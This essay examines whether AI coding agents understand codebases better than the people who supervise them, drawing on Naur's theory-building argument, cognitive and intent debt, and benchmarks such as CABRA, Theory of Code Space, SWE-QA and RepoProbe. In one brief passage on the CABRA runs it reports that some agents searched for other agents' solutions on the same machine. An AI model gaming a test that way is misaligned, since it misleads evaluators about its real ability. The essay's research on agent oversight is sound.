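# Whether AI coding agents can understand their own codebases better than the people who supervise them

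## Coding agents, their supervisors and what it means to understand a codebase

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading, searching, editing and executing code. Given a task in plain language, it can find the relevant files in a software project, change them, run the project's tests and return working software. A project's source files make up its codebase, which developers keep in a repository along with the history of every change. For most of the history of programming, the people who understood a codebase best were those who had written it. Agents have weakened this link between writing code and understanding it. At some companies they now write most of the new code, while people set the tasks, review the results and answer for what goes wrong.

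A "supervisor" here is anyone who oversees a coding agent, whether or not they read every line of its code. Whether an agent can understand its code better than its supervisor does matters in practice because somebody has to judge whether a change is safe. If the agent understands the code better than that person, the judgement relies heavily on the agent's own account.

### How a coding agent works

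The model in a coding agent only turns text into more text. A surrounding program, the harness, supplies its tools, runs them and controls which text reaches the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the local environment and the user's request. The model replies with either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that prints a file. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message without a tool request.

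*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents a teaching agent, Ark, whose central loop takes only 18 lines of Python. Ark's five tools let it list files, read a file, search for text, run the tests, and finish by returning a patch (a list of the lines to remove and add). While building Ark, Valente noticed that the model sometimes wrote patches for files it had never opened, and added an instruction to read every file before changing it. An agent can therefore change code it has not read, and a line in the harness's instructions may be what stops it.

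A language model keeps nothing from one query to the next, so the harness has to resend whatever the model should take into account. All of this must fit into the context window, the limited amount of text that the model can handle at one time. Bolin notes that a single request can set off hundreds of tool calls, which may fill the window. The harness then replaces the conversation with a shorter version, a step called compaction. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, uses a summary that keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code but may drop detailed instructions from early on. Ark uses a cruder method, passing on only the four latest steps in full, with a list of the files and searches that came before. Claude Code can also hand part of a job to a subagent, which reads files in its own context window and returns a summary. So when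 an agent is said to have read a file, the model may have the file's text in its context window or only a summary of it.

A session is one continuous run of an agent. In Claude Code, each new session starts with a fresh context window and no memory of the earlier conversation. The harness saves a transcript to disk, and a person can reopen it to continue the conversation. Unless someone does this, the new session has the files, the recent change history and whatever saved notes the harness loads at the start.

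### One feature, from request to merge

Suppose the supervisor of an online shop's software asks an agent to let customers cancel an order within an hour of placing it. The supervisor starts out knowing more than the agent, including which complaints prompted the request and what the shop promises its customers. The agent has only the one-sentence request and any context file, which is a text file of project instructions that the harness loads when a session starts.

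The agent finds and reads the code that handles orders. It discovers a scheduled job that sends new orders to the warehouse every thirty minutes, so an order may be on its way before the hour is up. The agent learns a great deal about the code at this stage, but very little of it reaches the supervisor, who sees file names scroll past on a screen. Codex even returns the model's reasoning in encrypted form, with a short readable summary.

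A supervisor who wants to learn more can slow the agent down here. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores and proposes a plan without editing source files, and a person can interrupt the agent at any point. If the plan mentions the warehouse job, the supervisor learns of the job or remembers it. They may also tell the agent that the orders go out in batches because the warehouse charges the shop for every transmission, a fact that no file contains.

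Then the agent edits the code and runs the tests. The first run fails because a cancelled order refunds the customer but doesn't return the item to stock. The agent reads the error, fixes the code and runs the tests again. It has now seen how two parts of the system interact. The supervisor comes back from a meeting to find every test passing, and misses that interaction unless the agent mentions it in its closing message.

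The finished work goes into a pull request, a proposed set of changes with a written description, which someone reviews before merging it into the main codebase. This review is the supervisor's best chance to catch up, and how far they do depends on whether they read the description, read the changed lines, or run the program and try to cancel an order. Their comments go back to the agent as new input. The session ends after the merge, and the agent loses what it learned about the stock failure and any designs it tried and dropped, unless that was recorded in the code, the pull request or a saved note. The supervisor keeps whatever they remember. When customers write in a week later to say that they mostly wanted to correct a delivery address, not cancel, the supervisor hears about it, but the agent doesn't until someone types it in.

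### How much of the code agents write

Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September 2026, according to a securities filing reported in TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026). In the third quarter, the amount of code contributed per engineer per day was more than 45 times the 2024 average, according to the same filing.

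Such figures depend on what counts as "the code". The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that earlier in the year Anthropic put Claude's share of the code entering production at more than 80%, and its leadership estimated more than 90% including scripts and experiments. Output per engineer in the second quarter was eight times the 2024 level. The jump from eight to 45 within a quarter is so steep that a change in the counting may explain part of it.

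Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous autumn. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) compares that figure with a survey by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, whose respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. "AI-generated" is broader than "written by an agent" because it can include suggestions that a person accepts while typing. The number of pull requests drafted by agents is a closer measure of agents' work. On GitHub, the largest host of repositories, more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

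None of these numbers measures who made the decisions. A person may have specified a feature down to its function names and left the agent to type it, or may have asked for "a cancel button" and accepted whatever the agent wrote.

### Four things to understand

"Understanding the codebase" runs together at least four kinds of knowledge, and an agent and its supervisor do not have equal access to them.

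Structure is how the parts of a codebase fit together, such as which files handle orders and what else depends on them. Behaviour is what the program does when it runs, including with odd inputs or two customers at once. An agent is well placed to understand both. It can learn the structure by searching all the files, and it can observe much of the behaviour by running the code, though a test environment seldom reproduces everything that happens with real customers and a real warehouse.

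Design rationale means the reasons why the code is built one way and not another. The files help much less with these. They show that orders go out every thirty minutes, but the warehouse charges behind that interval may exist only in an old contract and in one person's memory. When an agent made the choice itself, it may know the reasons better than the supervisor, who never read the session in which they came up.

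The last kind of knowledge is whether the software does what users need. Passing tests cannot establish this, because the tests are based on somebody's belief about what users need. The cancel feature in the example would have passed them all. The evidence comes from customers, support staff and whoever agreed to the requirements. People usually hear it first, but a company could also give an agent its support messages to read.

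### How researchers measure comprehension

Comprehension is hard to observe directly, so researchers set tasks that a person with a poor grasp of the code should do badly.

| Measure | What the participant does | What it mainly probes |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Answers questions about the code from memory | Structure, as far as it has stuck |
| Tracing | Works out by hand what the code produces for a given input | Behaviour |
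| Predicting the effect of a change | States, before anyone runs the code, what else will alter or break | Links between structure and behaviour |
| Finding planted errors | Searches for faults that a researcher has inserted | Behaviour, set against what the code should do |
| Extending the code | Adds or alters a feature, which tests then check | Structure and behaviour together |

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, treat comprehension as relative to the developer's task, and their experiment measures it with planted errors. Participants wrote one short program themselves, produced another with a chat model, and read only the description of a third. The experimenter then put small faults into working versions of all three, such as a number off by one, a plus turned into a minus, or a reversed condition. The researchers measured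 how many faults each participant found and how long it took. They chose this measure partly because the task stays the same whoever wrote the code, and because a found fault is easier to mark than a free-text answer. They did not tell participants about the comprehension test until the programming was over, so that nobody would study the code unusually hard.

These measures were developed for people, and some of them work poorly for agents. Recall is weak evidence of understanding when the file is in the context window and the model can copy from it. An agent may find a planted error by running the tests without understanding the surrounding code, and so may a person with the same tools. Any comparison between the two has to specify what each may use and for how long. A larger gap is that none of the five tasks tests understanding of design rationale or fit with users' needs unless the researcher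 adds questions about purpose and has someone who knows the answers.

The usual measure for agents is the last one in the table. SWE-bench, a benchmark that academic researchers introduced in 2023, gives an agent an open-source repository as it stood before a past fix, along with the text of the issue that the fix addressed. The agent must change the code without seeing the tests, and it succeeds only if the tests tied to the original fix now pass and those that passed before still do. The agent's resolve rate is the share of tasks in which it succeeds. A high rate is good evidence that an agent can navigate a codebase well enough to make a bounded change, but weaker evidence that it could explain the system or predict the effects of a different change.

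### Which agent, and which supervisor

The title question has a different answer for each of three agents. One is the agent that wrote the code and still has the session in context, including the files it read, its failed attempts and the supervisor's corrections, except for anything lost to compaction. Although it may exist for only an afternoon, this agent has the strongest claim to know the code as its author.

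A fresh session of the same model has none of the earlier work in its context, so it reads the code as a newcomer would, only much faster. The codebase is then "its own" mostly in name. An agent with saved notes falls somewhere between a fresh session and the session that wrote the code. How close it comes to the latter depends on what the notes contain and whether anyone has kept them up to date.

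Supervisors' understanding varies as much. A supervisor who read every changed line this morning probably knows the code better than one who approved the pull request six months ago based on its description. It may also be wrong to compare an agent with a single person. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) points out that software development has never required anyone to understand a whole system, only that the team share enough understanding to change it safely. An agent could outscore each member of a team on a test of the entire codebase and still know less than the members do when they pool their knowledge.

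### Cognitive debt and intent debt

An agent can come to understand a codebase better than its supervisor does either because the agent improves or because the supervisor gets worse. Suppose there are a hundred questions about a company's code, and somebody must be able to answer 80 of them to change it safely. Today the supervisor can answer 75 and the agent 60. If better models bring the agent to 85, it overtakes the supervisor and the company is safer than before. If instead the supervisor stops reading the code and can answer only 50, the agent overtakes them without improving, and still nobody can answer 80.

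The supervisor in that example has cognitive debt, which is the gap between what people understand about a system and what they need to understand to change it safely. Storey uses the term for teams that gradually lose their shared understanding of their software (what the computer scientist Peter Naur called the theory of the system), while Oertel and colleagues apply it to one person doing one task. Developers have always inherited code they did not write, but Storey is concerned that the gap can now grow faster and is hard to notice. An engineer who contributes 45 times as much code as in 2024 has no more time to read it. Developers also have to form some picture of how code works in order to write it, even if the code is messy, but they can accept an agent's code without one.

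One sign of the debt is a change with results its author didn't expect, which is an unplanned failure of the prediction test in the table. Storey describes a student team that stalled in the eighth week of a course because simple changes kept breaking distant parts of its product. The students blamed messy code, but when questioned further, none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

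They had not written the reasons down either, which Storey calls intent debt. She defines it as the absence or erosion of explicit goals, constraints and rationale in anything a person or an agent could consult, such as a specification, a decision record or a test written to express a purpose. Cognitive debt lies in people's heads, so it weakens only the supervisor's understanding, while intent debt weakens the agent's as well. If the one person who knows about the warehouse's charges leaves the shop, a later agent may replace the half-hourly job with instant transmission, pass every test and run up a bill, and the new supervisor will have no grounds to object. Storey advises recording such reasons when the decision is made, because recovering them afterwards is difficult and sometimes impossible. A stronger model would not help here, because the fact it needs is not in the repository.

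## Arguments about whether an agent can hold the theory of a program

In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is the knowledge programmers build up while doing it, which he called the theory of the program. He thought code and documents could never carry all of this knowledge. If he was right, an agent that reads every file in a repository still lacks something the programmers knew. A supervisor who has only read the code may lack it too.

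### What Naur meant by a theory

Naur took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do something well and can also explain it, answer questions about it and argue about it. To have the theory of Newton's mechanics, a person must know the formulas and also recognise that the same laws apply to a pendulum and to a planet. Naur held that rules cannot capture this recognition of likeness, just as they cannot capture how people recognise a face or a tune.

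According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can do three things:

- explain what in the world each part of the program deals with, and how the program handles it;
- explain why each part is the way it is;
- respond well to a request for a change, by seeing how the new demand resembles what the program already does.

In the shop, such a person knows that the half-hourly job sends a batch of orders to a real warehouse, and can explain how the charges justify that interval. If someone asked them to let customers cancel within an hour, they might reply that the next transmission is a more natural deadline.

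Naur's main evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Group A had written a compiler for one programming language. Group B needed one for a modest extension of that language on a different computer, and contracted with group A for the annotated code, extensive written design discussion, and personal advice. Group B then submitted its designs for the extensions to group A. In several major cases, group B's designs made no use of facilities that were already built into the compiler and discussed at length in its documentation. They relied instead on patches that would have destroyed the power and simplicity of the original design. Group A's members saw the problem instantly and proposed simple solutions within the existing structure.

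After group B got its compiler, other programmers in the same organisation took it over without group A's guidance. About ten years later, a member of group A found that its original structure was still visible, but years of shapeless additions had made that structure useless.

Naur considers a program dead once the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs. He argues that newcomers can acquire the theory only by working closely with people who have it, and that re-establishing it from documentation alone is "strictly impossible". He then softens this, saying that an attempt would be costly and might produce a theory that differs from the original and doesn't quite fit the code. He would rather let the new team discard the code and solve the problem from scratch.

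### The argument against agents

Burke (2026), in *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents*, argues that if Naur is right, a model cannot learn the theory of a program because it doesn't change while it works, so the programmer still has to hold the theory. Burke then explores an alternative. The blogger Dave (2025), in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and then come back*, argues that theories come from doing the work, that language models only take in the output of other people's work, and that any appearance that they can explain a program is an illusion.

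The argument has three premises:

1. A theory exists only in a human mind.
2. An agent keeps nothing between sessions, so each new session has to start from text.
3. Text cannot convey the theory.

If theories can exist only in human minds, that alone is enough to show that an agent cannot hold the theory of a program. The claims about memory and text support that conclusion only together, and only for a new session, not for the one that wrote the code.

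### Whether a theory needs a human mind

Naur argued that the theory of a program is "inextricably bound to human beings" because nobody can state the relevant similarities as rules. In 1985 it was natural to conclude that a computer could not grasp them, since a program was a set of rules that somebody had written. But a language model learns to match one piece of code to another from examples, without anyone writing the rules. Naur's reason therefore leaves open whether a trained model could have a theory.

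Ryle's work also makes it harder to call the agent's explanations an illusion. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), to have a theory is to be prepared to state it or apply it when the occasion arises, and Ryle rejected the idea of mental acts that happen "behind locked doors". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* notes that he is widely thought to have argued for behaviourism, which explains talk about minds in terms of what people do or would do. On that reading, an agent that could do everything a theory-holder can do would have the theory. But Ryle required more than recitation, since a child can recite the multiplication table by rote. Mastery of Euclid, for example, includes solving new problems and answering objections. So researchers can test a version of Dave's charge by giving an agent demands unlike anything in its training data, which it should fail to meet if it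 only imitates understanding.

The software engineer Goedecke, in *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, thinks agents build theories because their logs show them forming a hypothesis about the system, checking it and revising it. He refuses to believe that anything could debug a million-line codebase without a theory of it. He grants that working changes alone are weaker evidence, since an agent may be matching the program to similar ones in its training data, or building small local theories that fail once too many changes depend on them.

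Some evidence also counts against the claim that models never do the work. *Knowledge as Code* (Monperrus, 2026) analysed 29,260 logs from the author's own use of coding agents. About a quarter of the lines of code the agents wrote were in throwaway programs, which they ran once to find something out and never saved. In the Claude Code sessions, 11.6% of edits to saved code and data files contained a name or number that had first appeared in the output of something the agent ran. Copying a number from an output is not the same as understanding it, and one researcher's projects may be unusual, but these agents were doing experiments as well as reading.

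### Whether rebuilding a theory counts as having it

The premise about memory is true of the model. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) points out that this is why a researcher can reset an agent and replay a task from the same starting point. Ryle defined having a theory as having "got and not forgotten it", so by his definition an agent's theory ends with its session unless someone reopens that session. Goedecke considers it a big handicap that agents have to reconstruct the theory every time.

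A person who needs five minutes with their own old code before answering a question about it surely still has the theory, if a rusty one, so a short delay cannot disqualify an agent that takes five minutes to reconstruct the theory. Inaccuracy might disqualify it, because two sessions could read the same files and arrive at different explanations of them. Naur saw this risk in any revived theory.

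Knowing where to look is harder still. Group B had the documents and presumably time to read them, yet it didn't see that certain passages were relevant to its problem. Suppose the shop already has code that restocks returned goods. Someone who holds the theory will think of that code as soon as they hear the word "cancel", while a newcomer has to think of searching for it. A rebuilt theory is as good as a remembered one only if whoever holds it thinks of such code without being prompted.

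Agents might instead follow Naur's advice and start afresh. *ProgramGym* (2026) describes a system in which agents reproduce an existing program from its usage documentation and a running copy. One stage works out the required behaviour, and separate sessions then write and review the new code, passing written reports between them. This could recover what a program does, but it gives the agents no direct access to the reasons for that behaviour. Ginac (2026), in *Epistemological Debt*, argues that the value of rewriting lay in what people learned by doing it, and worries that an agent can now produce the new code while people learn nothing.

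### Whether text can carry a theory

Monperrus quotes Naur's conclusion that text is insufficient and claims the opposite. Agents retain nothing between sessions, so the theory must be stored outside them, mainly in the code. Unlike a programmer's memory, code is something anyone can run to check whether it still holds. In one of Monperrus's examples, a simplified radiotherapy program stores the measured output of a particular machine, and a test repeats the measurement and fails if the machine has drifted.

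This argument relies too heavily on the word "must", which establishes where a new session would have to find the theory but not whether the theory is there. Monperrus and Naur also mean different things by knowledge. Monperrus follows the philosopher Karl Popper, for whom a library can contain knowledge that nobody currently knows, whereas Naur means an ability to use it. So a repository could contain every relevant fact and still leave its reader in group B's position.

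Monperrus concedes that goals, values and the reasons behind a choice cannot be executed. They have to go into comments, which tests don't check, so for design rationale the claim rests on prose rather than code. Even the parts that tests could check may go untested. Of 41 entirely agent-written repositories in the study, 33 had no test suite.

The case for explaining programs in prose predates Naur's paper. Knuth's *Literate Programming* (1984) proposed that programmers write programs as essays for human readers, with the code embedded in the explanation. His WEB system generates both a readable document and a runnable program from one source file. His worked example prints the first thousand prime numbers, and the text explains that the program will store all the primes in a table so that finding them and printing them remain separate problems. Someone reading only the code would see the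 table and have to guess the reason for it. Ryle gives this view some support, since he thought that an intelligent pupil could acquire a theory through lessons and that Newton's books had passed on at least parts of Newton's theory.

Burke built notlob, a literate programming system for people and agents to share, and reports mixed experience with it but no controlled evaluation. Agent sessions that Burke set up as critics found bugs and places where the prose and code no longer matched. But agents tended to neglect the files meant to hold the design. While building notlob, they created a formal grammar for the language and then handled many of its keywords in separate Python code. In a game built with notlob, the prose stated mathematical properties that the game depended on, but the agent wrote no property tests for them. Burke saw this pattern, which looks a lot like group B's patches,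 with four kinds of file, and each time a person had to step in.

Dominic Fox's *Holding A Theory*, an essay on the codepoetics blog, argues that group B had the same information as group A but didn't know which parts of it mattered. Fox thinks language models lack a theory of the program in much the same way, though they are very good at following the traces of one in the code. If so, the remedy would be better teaching, with documents that lead the reader to the right facility. This fits Naur's account, in which the documentation already described the neglected facilities. His case shows that readers can fail to use a theory that somebody has written down, but it doesn't show that nobody can write one down. Group A's advice presumably came in words too, but it answered a particular mistake that group A had just seen.

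### Whether the supervisor has the theory

If text cannot convey a theory, that is a problem for anyone who learns the code by reading it. Supervisors start out knowing more than the agent about what users want, but Naur also required anyone who holds the theory to be able to explain every part of the program, and a supervisor who skimmed the pull requests can't do that.

Ginac argues that even careful review doesn't keep a theory current, and illustrates this with an invented engineer who designed the retry logic of a payment service. Over six months she approves a series of generated changes to it. When customers report duplicate charges, she goes straight to the check she built to prevent them and finds it working. Her theory still accurately describes the system she designed, but one of the changes moved the point at which the program creates a payment's identifying key, so every retry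 now looks like a new payment.

Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, is more hopeful about reading. He argues that a developer can gain a deep theory of a module they never touched by reading it and reasoning it through, and can also merge a module without understanding any of it. Goedecke's account of his own work suggests what better supervision involves. He rejects about 80% of what his agents produce because it conflicts with his picture of the system. He then explores the code for the rest, tests it by hand, and submits about half of it. His role is like group A's, and the agents' role is like group B's. A supervisor who approves nearly everything may have an equally good theory, but nobody can tell from the approvals.

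If neither the agent nor the supervisor ever forms a theory of the program, the result is an extreme case of cognitive debt, and in Naur's terms the program is already dead when it ships.

### What each view predicts

Naur's three criteria are all abilities, so researchers can test both agents and people for them. e4b4.eu's *The Fundamental Misunderstanding Fueling the AI Coding Hype* says language models lack all three, partly because they duplicate code instead of reusing what exists. An experiment can check whether they do this. Wheeler suggests further signs of having a theory, such as being able to distinguish a program's essential behaviour from its incidental behaviour and reconstruct the reason for a decision.

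The resolve rate cannot show whether an agent holds a program's theory. Naur observed that programmers can usually make a given change in many correct ways, only some of which fit the theory. Group B's patches might have passed every test. Naur thought that only a person with the theory could judge the fit, which is a problem for code that no person wrote. Explanations also need an outside check, because an agent or a supervisor can offer a plausible reason that was never the real one.

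Naur and Knuth wrote about people, so the table extends their views to agents.

| View | A new agent session | The supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Naur: text cannot convey the theory | Passes tests but bypasses the existing structure; extra documents help little, while advice from someone with the theory helps a lot | Spots bad changes quickly after working on the code, but not after only reading it |
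| Monperrus: the theory lives mainly in the code | Does about as well as the session that wrote the code wherever tests cover the behaviour; goes wrong over goals and reasons | Adds most on goals and reasons |
| Knuth and Burke: good prose can carry the theory | Improves clearly when prose explains the reasons | Improves with the same prose |
| Fox: readers miss what matters | Improves when someone points to the right passage, with no new information | Improves in the same way |

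A single change is a weak test of these views, because a patch that ignores the design may do no visible harm at first. The compiler in Naur's example took about ten years to reach the state that a member of group A heard about. If Naur is right about agents, their changes should keep passing the tests while new features become steadily harder to add. If Monperrus is right, a good test suite should prevent most of that difficulty, even if the agent starts every session with no memory of the previous one.

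## Controlled tests of how agents explore and explain unfamiliar code

Several groups have given agents code generated by a script or taken from an open-source project, then tested what the agents could work out about it. As in a fresh session, the agents start with the files and whatever their model retains from training. Experiments on code that agents wrote raise further questions.

### What agents do before and after the first edit

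An agent's log shows which files it opened and which commands it ran. In *Code Understanding Is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026) sorted the tool calls in tens of thousands of such logs by purpose.

| Type of call | Share of calls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | 36% | Changing lines in the program |
| Read | 22% | Printing a file |
| Analyse | 14% | Running a short script that lists which functions call which |
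| Search | 11% | Looking for a function's name |
| Test | 8% | Running test cases |
| Other | 9% | Installing a package |

A small language model assigned the labels, and a researcher who labelled a sample blind chose the same label 94% of the time. The team counts reading and analysing as understanding, but not searching, because earlier research on programmers treats searching for a name as a step before understanding. The logs fit that view, since agents followed a search with a read more often than with an edit (19% against 12%).

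Agents did almost half of their reading and 40% of their analysis in the first quarter of a session. But they did 31% of their reading and 44% of their analysis after they had started to edit. They start with a partial understanding of the code and learn the rest as they work, just as the agent in the shop learned about returned stock from a failing test.

The logs come from CABRA, a set of 6,840 programming tasks that the team, based at Microsoft Research, published in October 2026. A script generates each program from functions that call one another and perform arbitrary operations on numbers, text or lists. One task is to add a parameter to a function and pass it down through every function beneath it, and another is to delete all the functions that the main program never reaches. Because the script builds the program, it can also determine the correct result, and it checks every function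 on 50 random inputs. Tasks grow from size 5 to size 200 along one of four dimensions: the functions to change, the functions to leave alone, the steps of computation to follow, or the extra instructions to obey.

Eight language models without tools did worse as the tasks grew. The team ran six agents in GitHub Copilot's harness in July 2026, and they stayed close to perfect on three of the four dimensions. Only long lists of instructions made them do worse, and the agent with Claude Opus 4.7 still did well with 200 instructions. On large tasks without such lists, GPT-5.4 Mini, a small model from March 2026, did better with tools than the larger GPT-5.5, from April, did without them. Some agents searched for other agents' solutions on the same machine, so the team reran a sample in isolation in September and found the same pattern.

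The agents did so well largely because they searched for names, wrote short programs that passed a parameter through every function at once, and ran any code whose result they needed, instead of reading the code closely. This weakens tracing as a measure of comprehension. Working out by hand what a function returns after 200 steps is hard, but an agent, or a supervisor with a terminal, can find out with one command.

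As tasks grew along three of the four dimensions, agents used more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for reading and analysis. They used more tokens for edits only when the number of instructions grew. The researchers therefore suspected that the hard part of a coding task is often understanding what to change. They checked this on public logs of runs by six models from 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real past fixes. Success correlated negatively with both the number of understanding calls (r = -0.200) and the number of edited lines (r = -0.159).

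Both correlations are weak. Their squares show that understanding calls account for 4% of the variation in success and edited lines for about 2.5%. The direction of cause is also unclear, because an agent that is lost will keep reading. Once the researchers allowed for differences between the models, total tokens predicted failure better than understanding calls did. The simplest explanation is that agents do more of everything on a hard task.

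### A task that needs much comparison and little editing

Balepur and colleagues tested their suspicion directly with a task in which the code gets harder to understand while the edits stay fairly simple. The agent receives two classes (self-contained units of code) that each do a long calculation. The calculations differ on only a few lines, but a script has disguised the shared part by renaming variables, reordering, splitting or joining lines, and rewriting the arithmetic. The agent has to move everything the classes share into a common parent class and leave only the real differences in the original two.

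Here is a small case of the same kind:

```
Class A, given x          Class B, given r
  p = x * 2                 x = r + r
  q = p + 3                 p = 5 + x
  s = q * q                 return p * p - r
  return s - x
```

Class B doubles its input by adding it to itself, and it combines class A's last two lines into one. It also reuses class A's names for different things, so x is the input in A but the doubled input in B. Both classes double the input, add a number, square the result and subtract the input. Their results differ only because A adds 3 and B adds 5. For an input of 1, A returns 24 and B returns 48.

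A correct solution puts the doubling, squaring and subtracting in the parent class and leaves one line in each of the originals. An agent that matched lines by name would compare two different steps of the calculation, because p is the doubled input in A and the doubled input plus five in B.

An agent scores a point only if it preserves the behaviour of both classes and leaves no more lines in each than actually differ. With 200 lines per class, there are 40,000 pairs of lines that might match. Accuracy fell as the classes grew, and the number of analysis calls rose far more steeply than the number of edits. Agents preserved the behaviour in over 90% of cases. They usually failed by leaving too many lines in the original classes, because they missed that two differently written lines did the same thing. They did much better when the researchers told them that exactly one line differed.

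Running the code is less useful here than in the other tasks. An agent can record the value of every variable and pair up those that match. But after the first real difference, every later value that depends on it differs too. In the example, with an input of 1, one class squares 5 and the other squares 7, so their results differ even though the operation is the same. From that point the agent has to compare what the lines do rather than the values they produce.

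Every agent's accuracy improved more when the researchers kept the original variable names than when they removed any other disguise. Claude Opus 4.7 was almost always right at 50 lines per class, but at 200 lines, renaming hurt its accuracy more than the other disguises did.

Balepur and colleagues suggest that agents rely too much on surface names. That is fair for this task, but trusting names is sensible in ordinary code, because programmers choose them to describe what things do. A person facing 200 lines of arbitrary arithmetic would surely miss what the agents missed too, and the experiment has no human scores for comparison. Relying on names becomes dangerous when they go out of date. If the shop's half-hourly job were still called `send_orders_hourly`, an agent that trusted the name would tell the supervisor that customers had up to an hour to cancel.

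The merging task is a narrow test of the ability to recognize similarities, which Naur thought essential. The agents have this ability, but it fails as the amount of code grows. The task does not test whether they understand the reasons for the code, because the code is arbitrary arithmetic with no reasons behind it.

### Asking an agent for its map of the code

Logs record what an agent read but not what it concluded, so in *Theory of Code Space*, Sapunov (2026) has the agent report its understanding as it explores. The agent has 20 actions to explore a codebase it has never seen. It can list a folder, open a file, search for a term, or look up a function's short description. A search returns only locations, so the agent has to open a file to see what is in it. After every three actions, the harness asks the agent for a map of the codebase as it then understands it, which does not count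 as an action.

The map lists the files, the links between them, and each link's type. About two thirds of the links are imports, where one file names another that it needs. The rest are harder to see. One file may call another while the program runs, pass data to it, or load it because of a setting in a configuration file.

Sapunov scores a map by its dependency F1, which combines precision, the share of the links on the agent's map that really exist, and recall, the share of the real links that appear on the map. A link counts only if the agent gets both files and the type exactly right. F1 equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If a codebase has 70 links and an agent reports 40, of which 35 are right, the agent's precision is 0.875, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.64.

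In the March 2026 experiment, the best two of six models were GPT-5.3-Codex, with an F1 of 0.676, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 0.664, both from early 2026. A simple program that opened the configuration files first and then followed imports scored 0.577. Claude's map was 98% correct but contained only half the links, while GPT's contained 60% of the links but had more errors. Both models found every link that ran through a configuration file but missed about 85% of the links where one file calls another. Some of those misses may reflect confusion over labels, since a file that calls another usually imports it as well.

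Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, built a map that reached an F1 of 0.33 by the ninth action, but a single later update dropped 12 correct links. Sapunov calls this forgetting, and suggests that the model may have written each map from scratch instead of updating the last one. The earlier maps were still in its context window, so the model had stopped reporting links that it could still look up. A supervisor who asked for an overview would still be misled. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash never dropped a correct link, so size alone does not explain the failure.

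Drawing the maps also affected the understanding of the code that they were meant to measure. When Sapunov asked GPT-5.3-Codex for only one map, at the end, its score fell from 0.676 to 0.538, the same as that of a program that opened files at random and listed their imports. When the model drew the intermediate maps but the harness deleted them from its context, it scored 0.464. So this model's understanding of the code depended heavily on having its earlier maps in context. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, keeping the maps made almost no difference to the links it found.

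In another comparison, the same two models had opposite results. GPT-5.3-Codex scored higher when it explored the code than when it received all the files at once (0.676 against 0.457), perhaps because the full text overwhelmed it. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored much higher with all the files (0.696 against 0.469). Both scored higher when Sapunov chose the most connected files for them than when they explored on their own, so neither was especially good at deciding which files to open.

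These results offer little support for a general ranking of models. Sapunov ran each model once on each of three generated codebases, which had 27 to 30 files and came from the same template, so the 0.012 gap between the top two models is too small to rank them. Rewriting the instructions raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 0.141 and Claude's by only 0.012, so part of what looked like poor understanding of the code was confusion about the answer format. The codebases also had file names like `mod_a.py` and no separate documentation, so they lacked the clues that agents in CABRA relied on. The more durable finding is that an agent can read a file and still omit much of its contents when describing the system.

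### Questions about a whole repository

A list of links doesn't reliably show whether an agent could explain the system. For *SWE-QA* (2025), Peng, Shi and colleagues collected 77,100 GitHub issues and extracted developers' questions from them. "How" questions made up 35%, "where" questions 28%, "why" questions 23% and "what" questions 13%. The team then wrote 720 new questions on the same patterns about 15 open-source Python projects. One question is where a plotting class converts between two coordinate systems before it draws a line. On average, an answer relies on about nine functions in three files.

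A language model and four experienced developers drafted the reference answers, and experts then reviewed and refined them further. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded each agent's answer against the reference, giving up to 20 points each for correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and reasoning. GPT-5.1 (November 2025) in the open-source harness OpenHands scored highest, with 70.79 out of 100. The commercial coding tool Cursor scored 70.66.

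These totals overstate how much the agents knew, because an answer can earn marks for clarity and relevance without being correct. GPT-5.1 scored 61.41 without seeing the repository. Access to the code raised its correctness score from 9.62 to 12.26 out of 20, while its clarity score fell slightly. The best agent in the test therefore earned only about three fifths of the marks for correctness.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RepoProbe*, tried to close this loophole by grading with checklists. Their 500 questions come from GitHub's discussion pages, where users ask for help and mark the reply that solved their problem. A model turned each of these replies into a checklist of up to four facts that a good answer must contain. The facts are worth nine points in total, and clarity is worth one more. The team also graded some answers with an overall rating like SWE-QA's. GPT-5.2, from late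 2025, got 91.3% on the overall rating and 76.3% on the checklist. The checklist scores also varied less when the team repeated the grading.

On the full set, all 20 models ran in the Claude Code harness. GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 62.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026, scored 62.1%. They gave complete answers to only 26.0% and 27.5% of the questions, respectively. GPT-5.4 scored slightly below the older GPT-5.2.

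Yang and colleagues also had a model sort the poor answers from three leading systems by cause. In about 19% of them, on average, the agent had failed to find the relevant files. In 33% it had found the code but misread it, and in 28% the explanation was too vague or incomplete. Invented files and functions accounted for only 4%. A supervisor who only checks that the files exist will catch few of the errors. To catch the rest, the supervisor would have to read the code, which the explanation was supposed to make unnecessary.

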